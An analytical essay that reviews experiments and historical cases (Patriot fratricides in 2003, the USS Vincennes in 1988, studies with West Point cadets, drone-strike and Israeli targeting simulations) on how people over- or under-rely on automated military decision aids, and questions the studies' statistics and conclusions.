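A common explanation for the artillery results is that a recommendation replaces the search for evidence. A participant who receives distances has to compare them, but one who receives a recommended pairing can just accept it, and may come to do so out of habit after a long run of good advice.

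But people may also check less because they have good reason to. With r again as the aid's reliability, let d be the chance that a check reveals an existing error, L the loss from acting on wrong advice and k the cost of a check. If L and k are in the same unit, such as the seconds an operator would give up to avoid the loss, a check is worth making when:

(1 − r) × d × L > k

Suppose a check takes 5 seconds and reveals 80% of errors, and the operator would give up 30 seconds to avoid a wrong pairing.

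| Reliability | Expected benefit of a check | Worth 5 seconds? | Wrong pairings accepted per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.6 s | Yes | 8 |
| 80% | 4.8 s | No | 20 |
| 95% | 1.2 s | No | 5 |

Raising the reliability from 60% to 80% more than doubles the number of wrong pairings that get through, even though the operator acts sensibly at both levels. It would be a mistake to call this complacency before working out how much checking is warranted, which depends on L and k as well as the error rate.

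In a laboratory, the loss from an error, L, is usually a lost point or a slightly smaller bonus. At a reliability of 99%, a five-second check is worthwhile only if the operator would give up more than 625 seconds to avoid the error. Most people would spend far more than ten minutes to avoid shelling their own side. A soldier could not justify skipping the check to save time unless those five seconds were critical, as they can be for a Patriot crew facing a missile. Students who rarely check may therefore be behaving sensibly in the experiment, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with real weapons.

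*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* supports part of this account, describing people as relying on flawed aids to save mental effort for other tasks. It also cites findings that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, because they expect perfection and overreact to mistakes. That error should make them check the aid more, so it can't explain why they check too little.

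The artillery experiment fits neither explanation neatly. As both explanations predict, participants whose aid was always right almost never pressed the button to see the distances, even though the researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect. With the 80% reliable aid, participants seldom pressed it when the advice was right, but when the advice was wrong, the low-enzyme group pressed it more than twice as often as the high-enzyme group.

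Someone who decides whether to check based only on the aid's overall reliability would check right and wrong advice equally often, because they can't yet know which it is. The low-enzyme group must have noticed a problem on the map before pressing the button. These participants were still searching the map themselves, so the number of button presses understates how much they checked.

Other evidence on rational checking is mixed. The students in Tatasciore's vehicle task did not ask for significantly more information when the penalty for a mistake was higher, although under the formula they should have. Gegoff and colleagues found a drop in caught errors with a more reliable Recommender, which fits the formula, but the effect of reliability across both displays was not significant (p = 0.11).

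### What would separate the two explanations

Rovira's comparison between information aids and recommendations can't show whether participants relied on recommendations irrationally. Participants with an information aid still have to compare the options themselves, whereas those with a recommendation can skip that work. A perfectly rational participant would therefore also make more errors with wrong recommendations than with wrong information.

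A useful experiment would require participants to view every relevant distance before seeing a recommendation, so that accepting it would no longer save effort. If people accept wrong advice only to save effort, they should then do as well as people given no advice. If they still do worse, the recommendation must be changing how they weigh evidence they have already seen.

A second experiment would vary r, L and k separately and record what participants look at, using eye tracking or figures that stay hidden until clicked. The experimenter could then compare each person's checking with the amount the formula gives. Participants who weigh the effort of checking against the risk of error should check more when errors become more serious and less when checks become slower. If participants keep accepting advice without checking when errors are serious and a check takes half a second, habit is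 the better explanation.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a task in which users search an aerial image for a target. Before searching, they choose whether an automated assistant or a human commander will point them towards it. The commander is always right but takes five seconds longer to answer. Users choose before they see any advice, so they can't yet have relied on it in place of their own search. Their choices show whether they consider a certain answer worth the extra time.

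The paper models these choices with instance-based learning, in which a person decides by recalling how similar choices turned out. A person who learns this way could check less after a run of good advice without estimating the aid's reliability. Lowering the aid's reliability without warning, say from 95% to 60%, would test whether people learn this way. A learner should start checking again after a few errors, while someone acting out of fixed habit would keep accepting the advice. The test works only if participants find out when they were wrong, and an operator who has redirected a missile may not learn of a mistake until the missile lands.

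## Patriot crews in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Air-defence crews in combat have made some of the mistakes seen in these simulations. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Both shootdowns began when the software misclassified the aircraft. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had accurate radar data on the airliner, but its crew believed an Iranian fighter was attacking them.

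### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry into the first loss, explains that the software recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. One is the lack of a reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio query that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. The radar screen shows the crew a symbol for each object's classification.

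*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains that what the crew can veto depends on the operating mode. Semi-automatic mode is management by consent, so an operator must approve before the battery fires. Automatic mode is management by exception, so the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

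Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. Hawley mainly criticizes the mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the software's decision.

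### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent, following the published speeds and heights.
2. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.
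3. The battery queried the track's IFF and received no reply.
4. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.
5. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board of inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq had. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but did not have the codes for Mode 1, the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have the full picture of the airspace.

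The IFF query gave the crew no independent evidence, because the software already counted a missing reply as a sign of a missile. A fuller picture from headquarters might have contradicted the software. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the board thought the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could be fatal if the missile was real, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

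The crew's decision was an incorrect acceptance, but it is harder to call automation bias because they had little other evidence to weigh against the software's classification. They may also have had no reason to suspect this type of error. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), Army tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor covered it in training.

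The number of friendly aircraft in the sky did give the crew one general reason for doubt. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, compared with nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If one flight in 1,000 had a broken IFF, about 41 friendly flights would have sent no IFF reply, more than four for every ballistic missile. Flight profile should rule out most of these as missiles, but it helps less when the criteria are broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.

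### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Meanwhile, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. The missile caused no casualties.

The Register (2004) reports that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk on 2 April. Interference between Patriot radars had created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. Ding explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when radars near each other followed the same aircraft.

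The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. The director did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found White's aircraft instead and killed him.

The standby rule was supposed to give people the final say, as under management by consent. But a single order both prepared the launchers and, in automatic mode, approved the launch. A separate command to fire would have removed the ambiguity. The loss counts as an incorrect acceptance, although the director never knowingly accepted the software's classification.

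An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18.

### Training and vigilance

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who helped investigate, thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that the Army had made the problem worse. After 1991, it had reduced its crews' experience and training. The training also relied on set drills, which taught crews to follow procedures but not to question the system's output. Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

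He had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his explanation is not just hindsight. But nobody compared crews with different amounts of training, so it's unclear whether better training would have saved either aircraft. Poor vigilance also explains little about the Tornado. The crew saw the track, checked its IFF, got no response and fired, all within about a minute. A more vigilant crew would have seen the same symbol and got no response either.

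Ding places more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software. They put off most testing with operators until the end of development, when changing the design was difficult and expensive. He cites an Army project that began by studying operators' vigilance, then reviewed 20 years of Patriot's development, and ended by warning against blaming operators too much.

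The Defense Science Board also found problems that a crew could not fix. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and air-defence systems shared too little information. The panel called for more operator control over the batteries. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. More time for human checks might have saved the friendly aircraft, but it could have let some of those missiles through.

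### What Aegis displayed about Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner's route took it towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what to do and wanted to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles.

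The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the data to the crew. The table is based on the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), especially the endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, the country's highest-ranking military officer.

| | What the ship's data showed | What the crew believed |
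|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Nothing definite, because Aegis could not identify types | An F-14 fighter |
| IFF | A Mode III reply | Also a Mode II reply with a code used by Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing, above 13,000 feet when the captain gave the order to fire | Descending towards the ship |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Unusually far from the centre for an airliner |

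The F-14 label probably came from an IFF mix-up. An operator had set his equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and he had to move this setting by hand to follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft's reply. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed the F-14 label.

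Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, another crew member reported that it was descending. Three others also believed this, though perhaps not independently. The investigators could not reconcile these reports with the recorded data.

### Why the crew got the altitude wrong

The official inquiries attributed the misreading to "scenario fulfilment", in which people interpret evidence to fit the situation they expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Once someone had labelled the contact an F-14, a descent fitted the attack they expected.

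The display also made the error easier to make. Aegis showed the altitude as a number but did not indicate whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a gun battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, told Ding that he had argued for a climb-or-descent indicator while the company was developing the system. Crew members may have mistaken the decreasing distance to the airliner for its altitude.

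Dotterway's 1992 thesis, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems*, offers a third explanation in a reconstruction that Ding summarises. Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and matched the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about 4474 would then have seen a correct report of a descent, but for the wrong aircraft. This would explain why several people agreed that the aircraft was descending, without assuming that they all misread the same numbers. It can't explain the F-14 label, which the crew had applied shortly after take-off.

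Stress probably made all these errors harder to catch. During the battle, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over. But stress alone doesn't explain why the crew mistook a climb for a descent rather than, say, a steeper climb. Expectation, confusion with the falling distance, and the changed track number would each explain why they saw a descent, and more than one may have contributed.

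Crowe thought the altitude error probably made no difference. An aircraft 9 miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack, and even without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". It was heading for the ship and had not answered radio warnings. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe says that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft was not joining the battle, and never received it.

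Crowe was defending his own forces and placed the main responsibility on Iran, so there is reason to treat his judgement with caution. Ding points out that the 153-page report never mentions RCA. But Crowe's argument raises a problem that better displays might not solve. If the crew treats an unidentified aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, correcting one wrong reading may not stop the attack.

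### Was it algorithm aversion?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) introduce their experiment with West Point cadets by citing the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Crowe contradicts the first part, saying that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft and that this was still left to human judgement. The crew therefore had no recommendation of "airliner" to reject. The Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner but did not prove the aircraft was one, since an attacker could use the same mode as a disguise.

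The crew ended up with a belief that contradicted the altitude data. This would be algorithm aversion only if crew members saw that the aircraft was climbing and dismissed the reading because it came from a machine. The evidence doesn't show that. The F-14 label suggests the reverse, because the crew seems to have trusted an electronic reading too readily. If Dotterway is right, they also believed the Aegis information about track 4474.

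The best evidence for aversion concerns the tactical officer who used Aegis data to direct the ship's movements and weapons. Ding cites a Newsweek investigation that described him as uncomfortable with computers. A fellow officer said he used his screen to hold sticky notes. His discomfort could have made him depend on spoken reports, including the false report that the aircraft was descending. But this is one colleague's account, and it shows at most that the officer disliked the equipment, not that he rejected correct advice. The identification mix-up, the display and the crew's expectations explain the known errors better.

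### Trusting the system more or less

More scepticism about the Patriot system's classification might have saved the Tornado, whereas closer attention to the altitude data might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. General advice to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have helped in one case and could have done harm in the other.

To judge which parts of the system to trust, a crew needs to know which items on the screen are measurements and which are conclusions, and how each can fail. When the Patriot software misclassified the Tornado, the radar was following a real aircraft, so the error was in the analysis. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the track itself was false, and a crew that trusted the radar but questioned the classification could still have made a mistake. On the Vincennes, the radar measurements were accurate and people did the classifying.

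In the Tornado and Vincennes cases, the crews also treated silence as a sign of hostility. An aircraft with a broken IFF or an airliner not listening to the right frequency can also be silent. The more often harmless aircraft fail to answer, the weaker silence is as evidence of hostility.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that asking for permission was often impractical against ballistic missiles because there was too little time. Patriot fired no more missiles, so the rule was never tested in combat in that war. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

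The Army also added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications, using situations like those of 2003. But it did not make the training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events did not follow the script. This is the most direct evidence on whether the changes worked, and it is discouraging, though he gives no error rates.

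The British inquiry led to recommendations that crews check their IFF with a control authority after every take-off and that the cockpit display a warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing them. Unlike crew training, these measures would address the missing IFF reply before the aircraft reached a battery.

Crowe recommended that the Navy look into changing Aegis to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and to separate vital information from the rest. He also wanted senior officers in the combat centre to confirm important reports, especially those that changed their understanding of the situation just before firing. His recommendations don't show whether the Navy made these changes or whether the changes reduced errors.

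A period without another loss would be weak evidence that the changes worked. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights. If the risk per flight stayed the same, a later campaign with 5,000 flights would have about a 78% chance of no losses. Simulators can provide better evidence if they include enough friendly aircraft. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, called for this in its 2005 assessment of Patriot battalions. Testers could mix silent friendly aircraft and ghost tracks with incoming missiles, then count how many of each the crews engage.

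## Identifying aircraft with AI advice: West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and let them keep or change their answers. The task was a simpler version of the situation facing the crew of the Vincennes, who had decided the aircraft was an F-14 before most of the evidence came in.

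### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The pictures showed only part of the aircraft, and in some harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden.

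The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. For example, after a participant answered "friendly", the screen might show that a partly tested AI had identified an enemy aircraft, repeat the participant's answer and prompt for a final one. Some rounds had no advice, and the first answer was final.

The software gave right or wrong advice at random, so about half of it was right, however well tested the adviser was said to be. With only two possible answers, such advice is no more useful than a coin toss. Someone who could identify 70% of the aircraft alone would have done best to ignore it, but participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment therefore shows how readily people follow advice of unknown quality, but it can't show algorithm aversion in the strict sense because the advice wasn't accurate enough to follow.

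### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human persuaded them most often, but among partly tested advisers, the AI persuaded them more often than the human did.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. Novices would distrust it, people with a little knowledge would overestimate it, and those who knew most would be calibrated, relying on it as much as its accuracy warranted. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

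They measured familiarity with AI (such as following news about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using applications such as translation software). A combined index gave knowledge half as much weight as either familiarity or experience. The table shows the predicted chance of switching after advice from an AI.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
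| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Switching rates do rise and then fall with AI knowledge, but they don't justify the labels on their own. If a 20% rate is a sign of aversion among novices, 16% among the most knowledgeable should be a sign of even more. Calling the most knowledgeable group calibrated requires knowing whether they switched at the right times. Horowitz and Kahn give some evidence of this for participants who did poorly in practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches that changed whether the answer was right went from wrong to right, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

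The right-hand end of the curve is also uncertain. In the fitted model for the combined index, x, the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds) change by:

1.289x − 1.547x²

The 16% in the table corresponds to an index of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At that score the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for someone with no AI background. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions on the knowledge quiz correctly.

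### The same task at West Point

In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, did the same task in the study that cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
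| Switched after well-tested advice | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after partly tested advice | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

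The cadets switched their answers about half as often as the public and paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. The researchers take this as a sign of calibration, since West Point tries to teach cadets to match their confidence in a system to its accuracy. In a real command post, a system's test record should be a reason to trust it more. In this experiment, however, the advisers differed only in their descriptions, and those described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, so the result also shows that a reassuring label can make cadets change their minds.

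Neither group treated AI advice significantly differently from human advice. They may therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answers out of a general willingness to take advice rather than special deference to machines.

The study's summary tables give much higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower these only to about 12% and 20%. Counting only the easier rounds doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because the public would then have had to switch in about 34% of the harder rounds, and difficulty added only about three percentage points in the original survey. Cadets switched less than the public by either measure, but the actual rates remain in doubt.

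### What counts as rejecting right advice

The table's rates for wrong and right advice are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. About half of those rounds had right advice, so participants could not follow wrong advice in them. In the researchers' regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%). The groups still differ, but when the advice was wrong, participants accepted it about twice as often as the table suggests.

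The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. They seem to count participants as rejecting the advice even when they were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI agreed. By these figures, both groups turned down correct AI advice in almost 90% of the rounds where they received it, which led the researchers to conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

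The arithmetic supports this. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds in total, and the design assigned AI advice to four-ninths of those, or about 524. The table's total of 516 is so close to this that it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice would have been right in about 258 of those 516 rounds. If all 229 "rejections" were genuine, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 rounds, although they had been right 77% of the time in practice.

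Most of the 229 were probably correct answers that the AI had confirmed. The similar percentages for cadets and the public are therefore weak evidence of whether either group is reluctant to take good advice. A proper measure of incorrect rejection would use only rounds where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right.

The study also doesn't cover missed warnings, because participants always had to identify the aircraft themselves before any advice arrived.

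### Does training explain the gap?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* draws a conclusion that the experiment did not test. The researchers did not train one group of cadets and compare it with another, or test the same cadets before and after a course. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that the results suggest training could be effective. He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

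The groups differed in many ways besides military training. West Point selects its cadets, and 59% of this sample were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. The public sample also came from several countries. The three-year gap between the surveys also matters because chatbots became common in that time. The researchers argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater exposure to AI reflects the later date.

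The gap between the cadets and the public was similar for AI advice (5.6 percentage points) and human advice (5.0 points). If AI training explained the gap, it should have been much larger for AI advice. The results fit better with something that makes cadets less willing to change an answer whoever advises them, such as general training in decision-making, greater confidence or greater skill at the task.

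Knowledge of AI also explains little of the gap between cadets and the public in the regression. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public. The regression adjusted for this difference and for practice scores, attitudes to AI, age and sex, but cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61% lower than the public's. It assumed that AI background has a linear effect, so it could miss part of a curved one.

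The earlier curve doesn't settle the matter. In the simple averages from the nine-country survey, switching peaked at an index of about 0.2, which would put the typical cadet well past the peak. The fitted formula peaks at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, which would put the same cadet at the peak. The two studies weighted the index differently, so any placement of cadets on the earlier curve is approximate.

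Skill is a plausible alternative explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The cadets had less reason to switch. In the nine-country survey, participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after receiving the AI's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

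The practice scores probably understate how much of the gap in switching is due to skill, because five rounds are a poor test of it. The cadets' advantage in practice was about one and a quarter rounds out of five, which on the figures above would lower switching by about two percentage points, while the summary tables show a gap of nine. If everybody in the nine-country survey had tossed a coin, the standard deviation of their scores would have been 1.12 rounds, and the actual figure was 1.21. Most of the variation was probably luck, so adjusting for practice scores in the regression would leave much of the effect of skill in place.

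A better test would randomly assign cadets to take a course on AI errors now or later, and give both groups enough practice rounds to measure their skill properly. The AI's advice would also need to be right more than half the time. If the course works, the trained group should reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

### Reversing a drone strike on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more switching in a simulated drone campaign. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol they remembered it carrying. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire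 a missile.

The robot introduced itself as able to process images but fallible, and it disagreed with a random half of participants' first answers. Holbrook's team showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the decisions seriously. Each participant did 12 rounds and never learned which answers were right.

| Result | 135 students, in the laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
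|---|---|---|
| First identification right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the students were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. These figures imply that they gave up about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed. Their accuracy still fell, because more of their first answers were right than wrong. They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so over all 12 rounds their accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, half the drop in the table.

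The online result is harder to explain. If participants had reversed 67.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, about 45% of their final answers would have been correct. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants kept right answers more often than wrong ones, which should have raised the figure above 45%, but the reported figure is 41.3%. First answers may have been more accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

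Holbrook's team suggest that participants might have noticed that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty. That would have been difficult in 12 rounds. If a person is right 72% of the time, a robot that is 90% accurate would agree with them in about eight of the 12 rounds, and this one agreed in six. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), so it made sense for them to defer to it when unsure. In both experiments, the people who changed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept it.

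The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reversed their answers about equally often with a physical robot and a projected one. Online, the reversal rate was 67.9% with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that displayed its answers in a text box. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people would have resisted the same random advice from a person.

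When the robot agreed, participants' confidence in their answer rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An operator who feels surer because a machine agreed may stop looking for evidence that both are wrong.

Participants were more willing to abandon an "enemy" identification than a "civilian" one. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. This is somewhat reassuring, but many participants still switched from "civilian" to "enemy".

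These results do not give an error rate for drone crews, because the participants were not military and the task, which was designed to create uncertainty and a sense of grave stakes, did not resemble real target identification. People can also sound more wary of such advice than this behaviour suggests. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly.

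If half of the aircraft advice contradicted the first answer, the higher switching rates imply that the public changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements and the cadets in 28%. The difference from the drone task probably has a lot to do with the evidence available. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the visible features with a guide, whereas in the drone task the symbol had disappeared and participants could check the robot's claim only against their memory.

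Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Their participants had already recorded a first answer before the robot spoke, so deliberation would have to involve more than that.

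## Approving strikes on an AI system's advice: Israeli and Australian experiments

Two research teams have tested military personnel on decisions like those in Holbrook's experiments, with different results. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers. Australian cadets watched videos with labels that imitated an AI system's, and the labels had no significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision.

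### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler copied the interface and functions of a real decision support system for targeting. Participants judged simulated strikes based on intelligence from either the software or human analysts. In an outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wrote that people might defer to software because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of the software's limitations and doubts about who answers for its errors.

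Participants preferred the human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that this preference was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

The article's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the results as strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Neither the abstract nor the Carnegie essay gives approval rates or effect sizes. With this many participants, a fairly small difference can be statistically significant. A gap of about six percentage points would be enough if each experiment had about 1,000 people, split evenly between the two sources and judging one strike each.

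The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show the operator more of the information behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, these reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky writes that more detail eliminated the gap between software and analysts. Both statements can be true if the remaining gap was not statistically significant, though that would not rule out a small difference.

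A reader commenting under Schneier's post says that the explanations were three points of source data for each strike and appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the evidence for their effect comes from comparing two separate experiments, and any other difference between the two could have contributed. The reader also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. This second-hand account suggests that approval also depended on factors unrelated to the quality of the intelligence.

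### What a lower approval rate means

Like any agreement rate, a lower approval rate for software doesn't show whether people decided well. Suppose 70 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 90 when an analyst proposes them but 80 when the software does.

| Source and extra rejections | Justified strikes approved, of 70 | Unjustified strikes approved, of 30 | Right decisions, of 100 |
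|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Software; the ten extra rejections are all unjustified strikes | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Software; the ten extra rejections are all justified strikes | 60 | 20 | 70 |

The same ten-point gap can make decisions much better or much worse. Officers who approve 80 of the software's proposals accept at least ten unjustified ones, so they may still be following the software more than its accuracy warrants, while following the analysts even more. Without figures for the software's accuracy, the gap neither rules out automation bias nor establishes algorithm aversion.

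Doubt about the software's accuracy could explain the stronger effect at high collateral damage, even if officers have no dislike of machines. The laws of war prohibit attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and an officer who is less sure of the target expects less advantage from hitting it. For example, suppose destroying a target is worth 10 on some scale, and the officer thinks an analyst's identification is 95% likely to be right and the software's 80%. The expected advantage is 9.5 with the analyst and 8 with the software. The officer would approve both strikes if the expected civilian harm were 5 on the same scale, but only the analyst's if it were 9. Whether this caution is reasonable depends on how accurate each source is.

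The effect of the explanations is ambiguous too. The gap could close because people approved more of the software's strikes or because they approved fewer of the analysts'. In the first case, the explanations led to more strikes, and it matters a great deal whether the extra ones were justified. In the Western Australian vehicle task, greater transparency led people to accept more correct plans but did not help them catch more wrong ones.

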